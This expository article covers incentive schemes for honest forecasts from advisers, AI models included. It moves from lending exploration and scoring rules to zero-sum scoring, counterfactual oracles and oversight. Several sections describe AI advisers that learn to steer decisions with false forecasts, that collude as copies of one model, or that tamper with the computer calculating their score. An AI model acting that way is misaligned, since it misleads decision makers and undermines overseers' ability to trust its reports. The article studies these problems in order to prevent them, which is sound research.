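The US Internal Revenue Service picks most returns for audit because they look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample. The sample for the 2001 tax year included about 46,000 individual returns. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas that flag suspicious returns. A random audit carries less risk than granting a loan at random, because the worst result is usually wasted time. Even so, honest taxpayers resent it, and the agency abandoned a large round of random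 audits in the mid-1990s after budget cuts and complaints about the burden.

### Harm, consent and the law

Exploration can seriously hurt the people it is tried on. Of the 1,967 borrowers Monedo chose at random, about 530 more defaulted than would have at the rate of its usual borrowers. Chien and colleagues point out that a default can damage a borrower's credit score and make later loans harder to get. A loan offer may also give an applicant false confidence that they can afford it. Defenders of exploration reply that wrong refusals hurt people too, and nobody counts them because they never appear in the record.

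A lender can reduce the harm by testing only near the threshold, as the South African lender did when it excluded the hopeless cases. The expected loss from a test is small when the decision is close. But this approach misses the errors furthest from the threshold. At Lender B, whose cutoff was 60%, a trial limited to forecasts between 50% and 60% would never have reached the self-employed applicants, whom the adviser wrongly put at 40%. An adviser that gained from hiding an option could also deliberately push its forecast below the tested range.

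It would probably be better to test heavily near the threshold and lightly everywhere else. Lender B might approve 5% of applicants in the 50–60% range and 1% of those below it. Self-employed applicants would still enter the record, and because the lender knows both probabilities, evaluators could combine the results fairly. The lender could exclude suspected fraud, as long as someone other than the adviser decides what counts as fraud.

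Another way to limit harm is to cap the losses, either by setting a fixed budget for test loans or by making each loan small. The median loan in the South African experiment was $127, although that was 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. But small loans limit what a lender can learn, because someone who repays $127 might not repay $10,000.

Exploration also means treating identical applicants differently. Chien and colleagues note that people may accept this in lending, but that it might violate the right to equal treatment under the US Constitution when the decision depends on whether someone is likely to reoffend. It is also hard to explain to a refused applicant why a similar person got a loan. One answer is that everyone in the same position had the same chance, which isn't true when the decision depends on which loan officer was on duty.

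How serious the objection is depends on what the test does to people. Under one-sided feedback, a lender never has to refuse someone at random, because it already sees how approved loans turn out. It only has to grant some loans it would otherwise have refused, and the applicants asked for those loans and can still decline them. A doctor running such a test may have to give a patient the drug that looks worse, which normally requires the patient's informed consent. A court that releases a defendant at random puts other people at risk without giving them a say.

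Consent is awkward even in lending. The South African lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part. If applicants knew, some might keep reapplying in the hope of a lucky draw. A lender could prevent this by using each person's first draw for any later applications, much as the Colorado child-protection trial kept each family in the same group.

Chien and colleagues also consider an alternative to lotteries called recourse, in which the lender tells refused applicants what they could change to get a loan. In the simulation in which random approvals brought a neglected group's approval rate to 14.6%, recourse brought it to 41.6%. But the simulation assumed that every refused applicant made the suggested changes, and recourse can't help people who were refused because of something they can't change. It also works best if the changes make applicants more likely to repay, and don't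 just help them meet the model's criteria. Even then, the lender wouldn't know whether its original refusals were right.

### People who won't follow exploratory advice

A bank can instruct its software to approve a loan, but a navigation app can't make a driver try an unfamiliar road. Each driver wants the best route today and gains nothing from information that will help later drivers. Economists and computer scientists study how an adviser can get such people to try unfamiliar options, a subject they call incentivized exploration.

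The classic scheme comes from a 2014 paper by Ilan Kremer and co-authors. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) illustrates it with two options of fixed quality, which can be thought of as routes. Route 1 is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. Route 2 has a 40% chance of having quality 1 and otherwise has quality 0. Drivers know these odds but not the results of earlier trips. Without advice, they would all take Route 1, because its average quality is 0.5 and Route 2's is 0.4.

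The app can get them to try both routes within three trips:

1. The first driver takes Route 1, and the app learns its quality.
2. If Route 1's quality is below 0.8, the app sends the second driver to Route 2. This driver knows the rule but not the result. Being sent to Route 2 means that Route 1 is somewhere between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average, so Route 2 is just as good a bet.
3. If Route 1's quality is above 0.8, nobody has tried Route 2 yet, and the app sends the third driver there. If the second driver has already tried Route 2, the app sends the third driver to whichever route is better.

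A third driver who hears "Route 2" can't tell whether the app is experimenting or has already found Route 2 to be perfect. There is a 32% chance that Route 2 has already been tested and is perfect, and a 20% chance that the app is experimenting. Given the recommendation, Route 2 has an expected quality of about 0.77 and Route 1 about 0.59, so the driver does better by following the advice.

The scheme works only because the app has information that drivers don't. Chakarov and colleagues examine what happens if each driver has a 50% chance of privately learning how earlier trips went, for instance from friends or the radio. If Route 1 had a quality of 0.6, an informed driver will ignore a suggestion to try Route 2, whose average is only 0.4. The app can't identify which drivers are informed, so it can no longer make a recommendation that all of them will want to follow. In this example, the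 app can still learn enough if it sends carefully chosen information instead of a recommendation and lets drivers decide. Chakarov and colleagues prove that in other cases no message would let the app learn enough.

Even when the scheme succeeds, the adviser has to hide from people whether they are taking part in an experiment. This is hard to reconcile with informed consent, and overseers have to tolerate secrecy from the system they are trying to hold to account. Paying people to explore avoids the secrecy, and other researchers have studied such schemes. The South African lender could have tried something similar by excluding the loans that the computer recommended when it calculated its staff's pay.

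## Rewarding advisers so that false forecasts do not pay

Many forecasting theorists hold that if an adviser earns more by understating the merits of a good option than by describing it honestly, the fault lies in the reward, which the decision maker can change. An overseer who takes this view has to choose a reward under which the adviser does best by reporting what it believes, even about options nobody will try. The overseer then doesn't have to find out which forecasts are false. The approach seems well suited to AI advisers, since their developers already choose the rewards used to train them.

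The obvious reward, a score for accuracy, fails if the decision maker simply takes whichever option looks best.

### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a decision maker asks one adviser to forecast every option and always takes the one with the best forecast, no payment rule can make full honesty the adviser's only best policy. Suppose one adviser believes that drug A works for 50% of patients and drug B for 25%, while another believes 50% and 5%. An honest report from either leads the doctor to prescribe A, so the hospital would pay either adviser according to how patients do on A. Both expect the same results from A, so they would expect the same pay as each other whether they reported 25% or 5% for B. No payment rule can therefore make the honest forecast of B the only best choice for both.

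A decision maker could settle for a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, which Chen and Kash (2011) define in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. Under this standard, an adviser never gains by lying, and loses by lying about an option that the decision maker then takes. Lies about the other options may not reduce the adviser's reward.

Othman and Sandholm proved that even the weaker standard cannot be met if the payment treats all outcomes alike, as the logarithmic and Brier scores do. Suppose there are two outcomes, success and failure, and let *G*(*p*) be what an honest adviser expects to earn when the option taken has a chance *p* of success. If the adviser is to gain nothing by steering the doctor towards a worse drug, *G* must never fall as *p* rises. But if the payment treats success and failure alike, *G*(*p*) = *G*(1 − *p*) for every *p*, so that, for example, *G*(0.25)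 = *G*(0.75). *G* must therefore be constant, which gives the adviser no reason to be accurate.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, that the payment treats outcomes alike, and that there is only one adviser. Each of the main proposals drops one of these assumptions.

### Paying more for options that are rarely tried

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that the decision maker always takes the best-looking option. In their scheme every option has some chance of being tried, and the decision maker divides the score by the propensity of the option it took:

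payment = (score of the forecast for *a*) / *P*(*A* = *a*)

Inverse-propensity weighting can be applied to pay by dividing the adviser's payment for each scored forecast by the probability that the decision maker takes that option. If an option has a 10% chance of being taken, the adviser is paid for its forecast a tenth of the time, at ten times the usual rate. On average, the adviser earns what it would have earned if the decision maker had taken every option and scored every forecast, so changing the decision no longer changes the adviser's expected pay.

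In the solar and wind example, the last trader wanted to correct the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3. The trader agreed with the market's 2/5 for wind but gained by forecasting that wind had no chance of success. Suppose the company now picks the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

| | Honest report | Calling wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Company's choice | Wind 90%, solar 10% | Solar 90%, wind 10% |
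| Expected pay for the solar forecast | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Expected pay for the wind forecast | 0 | −0.32 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Company's chance of a profit | 39% | 34% |

The trader earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast whichever option the company favours. Lying about wind now costs money, because a forecast of zero averages 0.2 at the true odds, scoring −1 if wind makes a profit and 1 if it makes a loss, while the forecast it replaced would have averaged 0.52.

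Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if each one might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

The drawback for the trader is that the payments are rare and large. The honest trader gets nothing 90% of the time. When the company does invest in solar, the trader wins 6.67 if solar makes a loss and pays 6.67 if it makes a profit. If the probability of investing in solar were 1%, those amounts would be 66.7, though the average would still be 2/9. A cautious human expert might refuse such a contract.

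The party paying for the forecasts bears a similar risk. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proves that the payer's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing any one option approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass this risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) offers a version in which forecasters trade securities, with the same expected payoffs, although the spread of actual payments can differ.

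The decision maker must also be willing to take bad options. In the example this does little harm, because the company's chance of a profit drops only from 40% to 39%. It would matter more if one option were a dangerous drug. Giving that drug zero propensity would remove any reason to forecast its effects honestly, since the theorem that every option needs a nonzero propensity has no useful exceptions. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat to take an option everyone believes is bad may not be credible. However, the decision maker can wait to see the forecasts before setting the propensities, as long as none of them is zero.

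Lending is a relatively easy case because the lender needs to randomize only approvals. Suppose Lender B approves a random 2% of the applicants its adviser opposes and multiplies the score on those loans by 50. An adviser that knows self-employed applicants repay 70% of the time but forecasts 40% would lose 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 in expected Brier score per applicant, whether or not the forecast led to a refusal.

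For AI training, the main difficulty is the amount of data needed. Hudson points out that very small propensities require very large amounts, and that human decision makers may not know their own propensities. The scheme can work in simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used such scores to reward agents who each held part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve a decision problem in which they saw only the chosen action's outcome.

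### Giving the adviser a share in the result

A company could instead offer its expert a percentage of the profit and follow the expert's recommendation. The expert then wants to recommend the most profitable option, and the company never has to choose a bad option on purpose. This scheme drops the assumption that the payment treats outcomes alike, because the expert now earns more from success than from failure.

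The company can also learn how good the expert thinks the recommended option is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every suitable payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert will buy until the next share costs as much as the expert expects it to be worth, so the company can infer that expected value from the number bought.

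In the drug example, a share could pay 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises steadily, so that *q* shares cost *q*²/4 in total.

| Drug recommended | Shares bought | Cost | Expected payout | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (works for 50%) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B (works for 25%) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The adviser would lose three quarters of its gain by steering the doctor towards B. An adviser that reports a success rate of *p* in effect buys 2*p* shares for *p*², so it gains 2*p* − *p*² after a success and loses *p*² after a failure. Chen and Kash attribute this formula to Othman and Sandholm, who had thus found a way around their own theorem for cases with two outcomes.

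With more than two outcomes, the decision maker can learn only the expected value of the recommended action. Suppose one product would certainly earn $50,000, while another is equally likely to earn nothing or $100,000. If the company paid extra for an accurate forecast of the range of possible profits, the adviser would wrongly recommend the more predictable product even if its profit fell slightly, say to $49,000. To avoid this, the company has to pay the adviser equally for options of equal value, so it can't reward the adviser for knowing anything else about them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies to any payment scheme that leads the adviser to recommend the best option. A company therefore can't use such a scheme to find out the chance of a particular disaster.

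Adding a second adviser can sometimes remove the incentive to forecast falsely. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one expert knows the best action and receives a share of the resulting payoff, while another forecasts what will follow and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The forecaster cannot change the decision, so it gains nothing from a false forecast.

Shares in the project can reward several advisers at once, provided that none of them can profit from its failure. But the decision maker can't pay each adviser according to how much its report changed the decision, as a prediction market would, so an adviser whose information turned out to be useless would earn money too. Oesterheld and Conitzer's best suggestion is to set each adviser's pay by how valuable its kind of information is likely to be, before anyone knows what the information is.

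### Paying for bad news

Giving an adviser a share of the results keeps it honest only if the share covers losses as well as profits. An adviser that received 1% of the profit on each good loan and lost nothing on a default would recommend lending to everyone. Developers can give a model a negative reward in training, but companies can't usually make an employee pay for a failed project. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask how a firm can get an early warning from a manager whose pay can't fall below a minimum.

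Suppose the manager earns a bonus of 100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. He learns privately that its chance of success has dropped to 20%. If he keeps quiet, his expected bonus is 20. If he speaks up, the firm will cancel the project, so he will report the bad news only if the firm pays him at least 20 for it. A firm that wants to hear about every project with less than a 30% chance of success has to pay 30. The payment for a warning therefore falls between the pay for success and the pay for an unannounced failure.

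This weakens the manager's reason to work hard, because cancelling the project removes the evidence of whether he did. Suppose projects have a 60% chance of success if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. Without cancellations, hard work adds 40 to his expected pay. With a payment of 30 for bad news, it adds only 30, because a lazy manager can report bad news and collect the payment.

Levitt and Snyder conclude that the firm should commit in advance to letting some projects run even though it expects to lose money on them. A firm that breaks even at a 30% chance of success might pay only 25 for bad news, so that projects with a 25% to 30% chance still run. This resembles exploration, except that its purpose is to keep up the manager's effort. If the firm can't make such a commitment believable, it may do better not to ask for warnings. The problem disappears if the firm uses the warning only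 to prepare for failure and lets the project run, because it can then still judge the manager by the outcome.

The manager here says yes too readily, whereas a lending adviser that suffers from every default is too quick to refuse. In both cases the decision maker has to pay something for a refusal, which produces no outcome, but paying too much would give the lending adviser another reason to refuse.

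### Advisers with other interests

Some advisers have a stake in the decision beyond what the decision maker pays them. For example, a model's vendor might earn a commission on one of the products the model recommends. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that the decision maker can cancel such an interest by paying the adviser a strictly proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision its forecast led to.

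In Boutilier's example, a strategy officer asks the head of a division to forecast demand for a new product. The officer will approve the product if the chance of high demand is at least 60%. The division head believes it is 55%, but approval would be worth $10,000 to her. If the officer pays her $1 million times the Brier score, raising the forecast to 60% lowers her expected payment by $5,000, so she gains a net $5,000 by lying. If the officer also deducts $10,000 whenever the product goes ahead, she gains nothing from approval and reports 55%.

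The officer has to know how much approval is worth to the adviser. If it is worth between $8,000 and $12,000 and the officer deducts $10,000, the adviser's remaining incentive to misreport is at most $2,000. She will then shift her forecast by at most about three percentage points, compared with seven without the deduction. A shift that small can change the decision only near the cutoff, where approving and refusing are about equally good for the company. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind, so a rough idea of an adviser's interests is still useful.

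The deduction may also make advisers unwilling to take part unless the decision maker pays them more. Boutilier recommends choosing advisers who have little at stake or whose interests are already close to the decision maker's.

But this model assumes full feedback. The company observes demand whether or not it launches the product, perhaps because rivals sell something similar. A lender would need to combine the deduction with a payment that also works under one-sided feedback.

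### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson keeps the accuracy score and the decision maker who takes the best-looking option, and drops the assumption of a single adviser. Each of *n* advisers forecasts every option. Once the outcome of the chosen option is known, adviser *i* earns

*S*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − (sum of the other advisers' scores) / (*n* − 1)

where *s*ᵢ is its ordinary score for the chosen option. With two advisers, each earns its own score minus the other's. The payments always sum to zero, so an easier option doesn't help anybody, because it raises both scores equally.

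The decision maker must also be optimistic, which means believing the most favourable forecast for each option. The table applies this to the drug example, with logarithmic scores and true success rates of 50% for A and 25% for B.

| Adviser 1's forecasts | Adviser 2's forecasts | Drug prescribed | Adviser 1 earns | Adviser 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% | A 50%, B 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
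| A 20%, B 25% | A 20%, B 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| A 20%, B 25% | A 50%, B 25% | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| A 50%, B 60% | A 50%, B 25% | B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If both advisers give falsely low forecasts for drug A, the doctor prescribes B and neither adviser earns anything. Either adviser could instead earn 0.22 by forecasting A honestly, because the optimistic doctor would believe the higher forecast and prescribe A. If one adviser gives a falsely high forecast for B, the doctor prescribes B and the honest adviser wins.

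Hudson's proof generalizes these two cases. An honest adviser never expects to earn less than zero, because no forecast does better on average than an honest one. The payments sum to zero, so in any equilibrium (a situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its own forecasts) every adviser must expect exactly zero. If one adviser exaggerated an option enough to get it chosen, another could expect to earn more than zero by forecasting it honestly. If one made the best option look worse than it is, another could forecast it honestly, get it chosen and again expect to earn more than zero. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all the advisers forecast it honestly.

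Hudson also proves that zero-sum scores are the only ones that achieve this while treating outcomes alike. If the hospital paid two advisers separately for their accuracy, both would still gain by making A look worse than they believe it is. Having several advisers is therefore not enough, and an AI company that only compared a few models' accuracy would be unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

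Advisers still have little reason to be accurate about options nobody takes. They gain nothing by lying about them, and extreme lies are risky. Suppose drug B works for 25% of patients, but Adviser 1 says 1%. Adviser 2 could claim 51%, get B prescribed and earn about 0.46, because a forecast of 1% scores even worse than one of 51%. But Adviser 2 can gain this way only if Adviser 1's forecast is below about 8%, so Adviser 1 could safely say anything from there up to 50%.

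A decision maker that wants honest forecasts for more options can make its choice partly random. With zero-sum scores, it can limit the random choice to options it is willing to take, whereas the scaled scores of Chen and colleagues require some chance of taking every option, however bad. Hudson also considers a decision maker that always takes an option the advisers disagree about, if there is one. In theory this makes the advisers honest about every option, but in practice even the smallest difference between their forecasts would make the choice arbitrary.

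The options must also be specific. If the choice is only "prescribe drug A", a pessimistic forecast might lead the doctor to use a lower dose, which would change the outcome the adviser is forecasting. Listing every dose separately makes for a long list, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can narrow it down by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options.

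### Testing zero-sum training

Hudson tested two versions of zero-sum training in the same toy setting where ordinary training had taught a model to steer:

- In one, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The training process treated the copy's forecasts as fixed.
- In the other, the model made two different forecasts and each competed against the other. The difference came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

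Both versions prevented the model from learning to steer. Its forecasts became more accurate for all actions, including those the decision maker didn't choose, and the decision maker's results kept improving past the point where they levelled off under ordinary training.

Hudson then applied both methods to a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the part of the training signal that passed through the decision. Using dropout to produce competing forecasts reduced it faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results. Hudson suspects this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The findings didn't change much with the Brier score, with more than two forecasts, or with a decision maker who averaged the forecasts instead of believing the most optimistic one.

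These results are encouraging about incentives, but the competing forecasts came from the same small network, so they drew on the same knowledge. Real advisers may know different things, and Hudson hasn't tested the method on real-world data.

### Decision markets

Hanson's decision markets also make forecasters compete. The decision maker opens a betting market on the results of each option, acts on the prices, and cancels the bets on the options it doesn't take. The main attraction of these markets is that anyone with relevant knowledge can take part, whereas the other schemes usually rely on a few chosen advisers.

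The solar and wind trader profited from a lie in such a market. If the company chooses at random and scales the payments, that lie is no longer profitable, and the incentives become the same as in separate prediction markets, one for each option. A trader who can trade more than once may still mislead the others and profit later by correcting them.

Prices can also mislead even when every trader is honest. Hanson calls this "decision selection bias" and says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he has discussed it since 1999 (futarchy is his name for government by decision markets). It arises when the decision maker learns something after the market has set its prices. Suppose half of all applicants with thin credit histories would repay a loan. A loan officer meets them, approves only the most convincing fifth, and 80% of those repay. Traders who bet on repayment "if approved" should forecast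 80%. A manager who took this as the repayment rate for all applicants with thin histories, and approved them all, would lose money on many of the loans.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight considers the bias a fundamental flaw and compares it to the problem with studies of vitamin D, where people with high levels live longer partly because they are richer, thinner and healthier. How serious the bias is seems to depend on who decides. A lender whose officers follow their own impressions has a lot of extra information that could cause it, while one whose software acts only on the forecasts has none. Choosing at random also removes the bias. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead avoid it by asking the adviser for a separate recommendation for each thing the decision maker might find out.

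### Collusion and shared mistakes

Zero-sum scoring seems the most vulnerable to collusion. If two advisers agree to lie, their payments still sum to zero, so together they neither gain nor lose under the scheme. If both come from a vendor that profits from drug B, they could both give falsely poor forecasts for drug A and collect the vendor's reward. The only deterrent is the 0.22 that either could earn by breaking the agreement. That might be enough to deter models from rival companies, but it is less reassuring for two copies of one model, because each may predict that the other will do whatever it does.

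Advisers who hold shares in the result have less reason to collude against the decision maker, because they all lose if the project does badly. Scaled scores can work with a single adviser, so the decision maker can avoid collusion altogether by using only one. Under either scheme, an adviser's outside interest can still outweigh the payment, unless the decision maker knows about that interest and deducts it from the payment, as Boutilier proposes.

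None of these payments can reward an adviser for knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose Lender B buys a second model that was trained on the same loans as the first and also gives self-employed applicants a 40% chance of repaying. The two models agree, each earns zero, and the lender keeps refusing these applicants, though 70% of them would repay. An adviser with a share in the profits would sincerely recommend the same refusals. But scaled scores require the lender to make some loans to self-employed applicants, which reveals the mistake.

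A second adviser helps if its mistakes differ from the first's. If one forecasts a 40% chance of repayment and the other 70%, an optimistic lender goes by the higher forecast, makes the loan, and can check both forecasts against the outcome. But the lender will also act on more forecasts that are too high. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is 55%, the cutoff is 60%, and each adviser's forecast is typically off by five points in either direction. One adviser alone would put the applicant above the cutoff about 16% of the time, but at least one of two independent advisers would do so about 29% of the time. Retraining can correct these errors because they lead to loans, whose outcomes the lender sees.

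### Unequal information

Hudson assumes in the proof that all the advisers know the true chances, and leaves loosening this assumption to future work. Without it, an adviser can gain by lying. In the drug example, suppose both advisers know that A works for 50% of patients, but only Adviser 1 knows that B works for 25%. Adviser 2 sincerely believes the figure is 5%. If both are honest, the doctor prescribes A and both earn zero. But if Adviser 1 claims that B works for 51%, the doctor prescribes B, which halves the patient's chance of recovery. Adviser 1 then earns about 0.08, because its exaggeration is penalized less than Adviser 2's honest mistake.

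This resembles the solar and wind trader's trick. An adviser gains when the decision maker takes an option that the other adviser understands poorly, whether or not the option is good. The danger is greatest when one adviser knows far more than its rival, which is also when its knowledge would be most valuable.

Giving advisers a share in the result works better when they have unequal information. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme in which each expert reports what it knows and holds a stake in the result. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this scheme, however the information is divided among the experts. Scaled scores also keep a single adviser honest when nobody else knows as much.

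### Stating the decision maker's goals

To give an adviser a share in the result, the decision maker has to put a value on the result. A bank can easily measure its profit, but profit leaves out the harm to good borrowers the bank refuses. An adviser with a share in the profit would have no incentive to avoid that harm, and a regulator might reasonably object. A hospital would have to weigh recovery against side effects, pain and cost.

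Accuracy scores don't require any of this, whether the decision maker scales them or makes them zero-sum. The advisers forecast what will happen, and the decision maker decides which outcome it likes best. Hudson sees this as a major advantage for AI safety, where nobody knows how to write down everything people value.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks. A decision maker that pays in shares doesn't have to write down its values in advance, because it can wait and judge the one outcome that occurs. With forecasts, it has to compare several sets of possible outcomes before any occur, which people often find harder than judging a single result. An adviser could also learn which forecasts look attractive before the outcome is known.

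Judging results afterwards can also fail because, as Hudson notes, some actions change what the decision maker values or its ability to report honestly how things turned out. For example, an adviser rewarded according to a patient's satisfaction rating could gain by recommending a sedative that made the patient easier to please.

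## Training an adviser that has no stake in the outcome

An adviser that is rewarded for its forecasts has something to gain from the decisions they lead to, so the decision maker has to ensure that it gains most by being honest. Some AI safety researchers would rather train an adviser that has nothing to gain from those decisions. They argue that if training never rewards an adviser for the effects of its answers, it has no reason to steer decisions.

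In the drug example, if the doctor's choice didn't affect the adviser's reward, the adviser would gain nothing by understating drug A's benefits or lying about any other untried option. The overseer wouldn't need to catch false forecasts, discover the adviser's outside interests or put a value on each outcome. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares such a system to a weather model, which has no stake in the weather.

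The difficulty is that advice does have effects, and an ordinary reward for accuracy depends on them.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about. If a prediction that a borrower is likely to default leads a bank to charge a higher interest rate, the borrower becomes even more likely to default. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction could bankrupt the company, and the system would then get full reward for accuracy.

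Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether accuracy rewards still encourage honesty in such cases. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have seen it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of *p*, the chance of a run becomes

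*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts would come true: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows what the AI would expect to earn from these and two others under the Brier score.

| Published forecast of a run | Actual chance once published | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

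The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly false and makes a run very likely, even though the AI could have honestly forecast 10%. Exaggerating improves the score because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, while the outcome becomes easier to forecast roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

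Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a dishonest forecast in some situations, even when only one forecast would come true. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. With two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as the overseer likes, but they must penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

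They also describe a way to avoid this by training the model without counting its forecast's influence. The developer publishes a forecast, sees how often bank runs follow, trains the model to match that frequency as if it were fixed, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on one that is accurate once published. In the bank example, a model that started at 40% would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. The training favours neither result, so the model isn't steering towards one, but readers could still end up with the bad result by accident.

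### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a more direct way to cut the link between a forecast's influence and its reward. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. The oracle gives a forecast, which nobody sees yet.
2. With a small probability, say 1%, the forecast stays hidden. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it.
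3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

The reward is therefore

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the forecast *o* stays hidden and 0 if people read it, *F* is the outcome, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Only hidden forecasts can earn anything, and a hidden forecast can't change the outcome. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

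This would remove the incentive to lie in the drug example. If doctors without advice prescribe drug A to 70% of similar patients and drug B to 30%, an honest adviser has an expected logarithmic score of −0.65 in the hidden cases. An adviser that gives drug A a 20% chance instead of 50% has an expected score of −0.81. The lie can't push the doctor towards drug B, because the doctor never sees the advice. Unlike the scaled scores of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require the hospital to prescribe a worse-looking drug on purpose. The hospital only has to withhold the advice at random, as the Dane County trial did, and train the adviser on the results.

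Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read them, investors and customers reacted, and each company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of its forecast. The network learned only from the cases in which nobody read the forecast.

The adviser's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody read, but not on forecasts people read. For example, it forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have made 6 with no published forecast, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. More training wouldn't have helped, since 6 was the correct forecast if nobody read it. The forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true after publication.

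The method is also more limited for untried options. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if people test the treatment when the forecast is hidden. If doctors would never prescribe it without advice, the oracle gets no score for its forecast. Hiding advice at random removes the reward for lying about such a treatment but adds no reward for being right.

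### Having people judge a random sample

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's version, counterfactual oversight, uses human judgment in place of the outcomes used by the oracle. For each decision, the system predicts what a human overseer would say after studying the case, and acts on that prediction. The overseer actually studies only a small random share of cases, and those verdicts become training data. For example, a bank's adviser might predict the verdict of a panel of senior loan officers on every application, while the panel spends a day studying one application in every thousand.

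The bank must choose which cases to use for training after the adviser has answered them. If the adviser can't predict the choice, the training cases are typical of those it handles, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the rest. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that this analysis applies more or less directly to supervised learning systems that people are likely to build anyway.

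Unlike a repayment score, the panel's verdict can cover a refusal. But the adviser learns to predict the panel, including its mistakes. If the senior officers also think self-employed applicants are bad risks, the adviser will keep recommending refusals because it correctly predicts that the panel would refuse them too. Christiano discusses two other limits in *Synthesizing training data*. The overseers have to remain available and competent for as long as the system runs, and they have to judge cases often if circumstances change quickly.

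Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that Armstrong's and Christiano's proposals are equivalent. Both train a model on labelled examples, keep the model's answers from affecting the labels, continue training while the system is in use, and pick the training cases at random. "Erasing" an answer means choosing that case for training. On this reading, a lender can use existing kinds of AI, provided it keeps some forecasts hidden until the loans have ended.

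Wei Dai doesn't think this makes an oracle safe, because training might produce a model that aims at something other than accuracy in the current case. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical computer has to calculate the score, so a capable model might tamper with it. Wei Dai replied that a model aiming for real accuracy and one aiming for a high recorded score would behave identically in training if no tampering took place, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores.

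Another commenter raised the more ordinary problem that if several organisations run their own oracles, each hides only its own oracle's answers. One bank might hide its adviser's forecast for a loan applicant while nine other banks act on forecasts from the same model. If all nine refuse to lend, the applicant may be less able to repay the first bank.

### A rule for the whole of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from scoring to everything that shapes the model. The core of the proposed system, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data and some neutral starting assumptions. The data label most text as a particular person's claim, so that the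 predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of repeating them.

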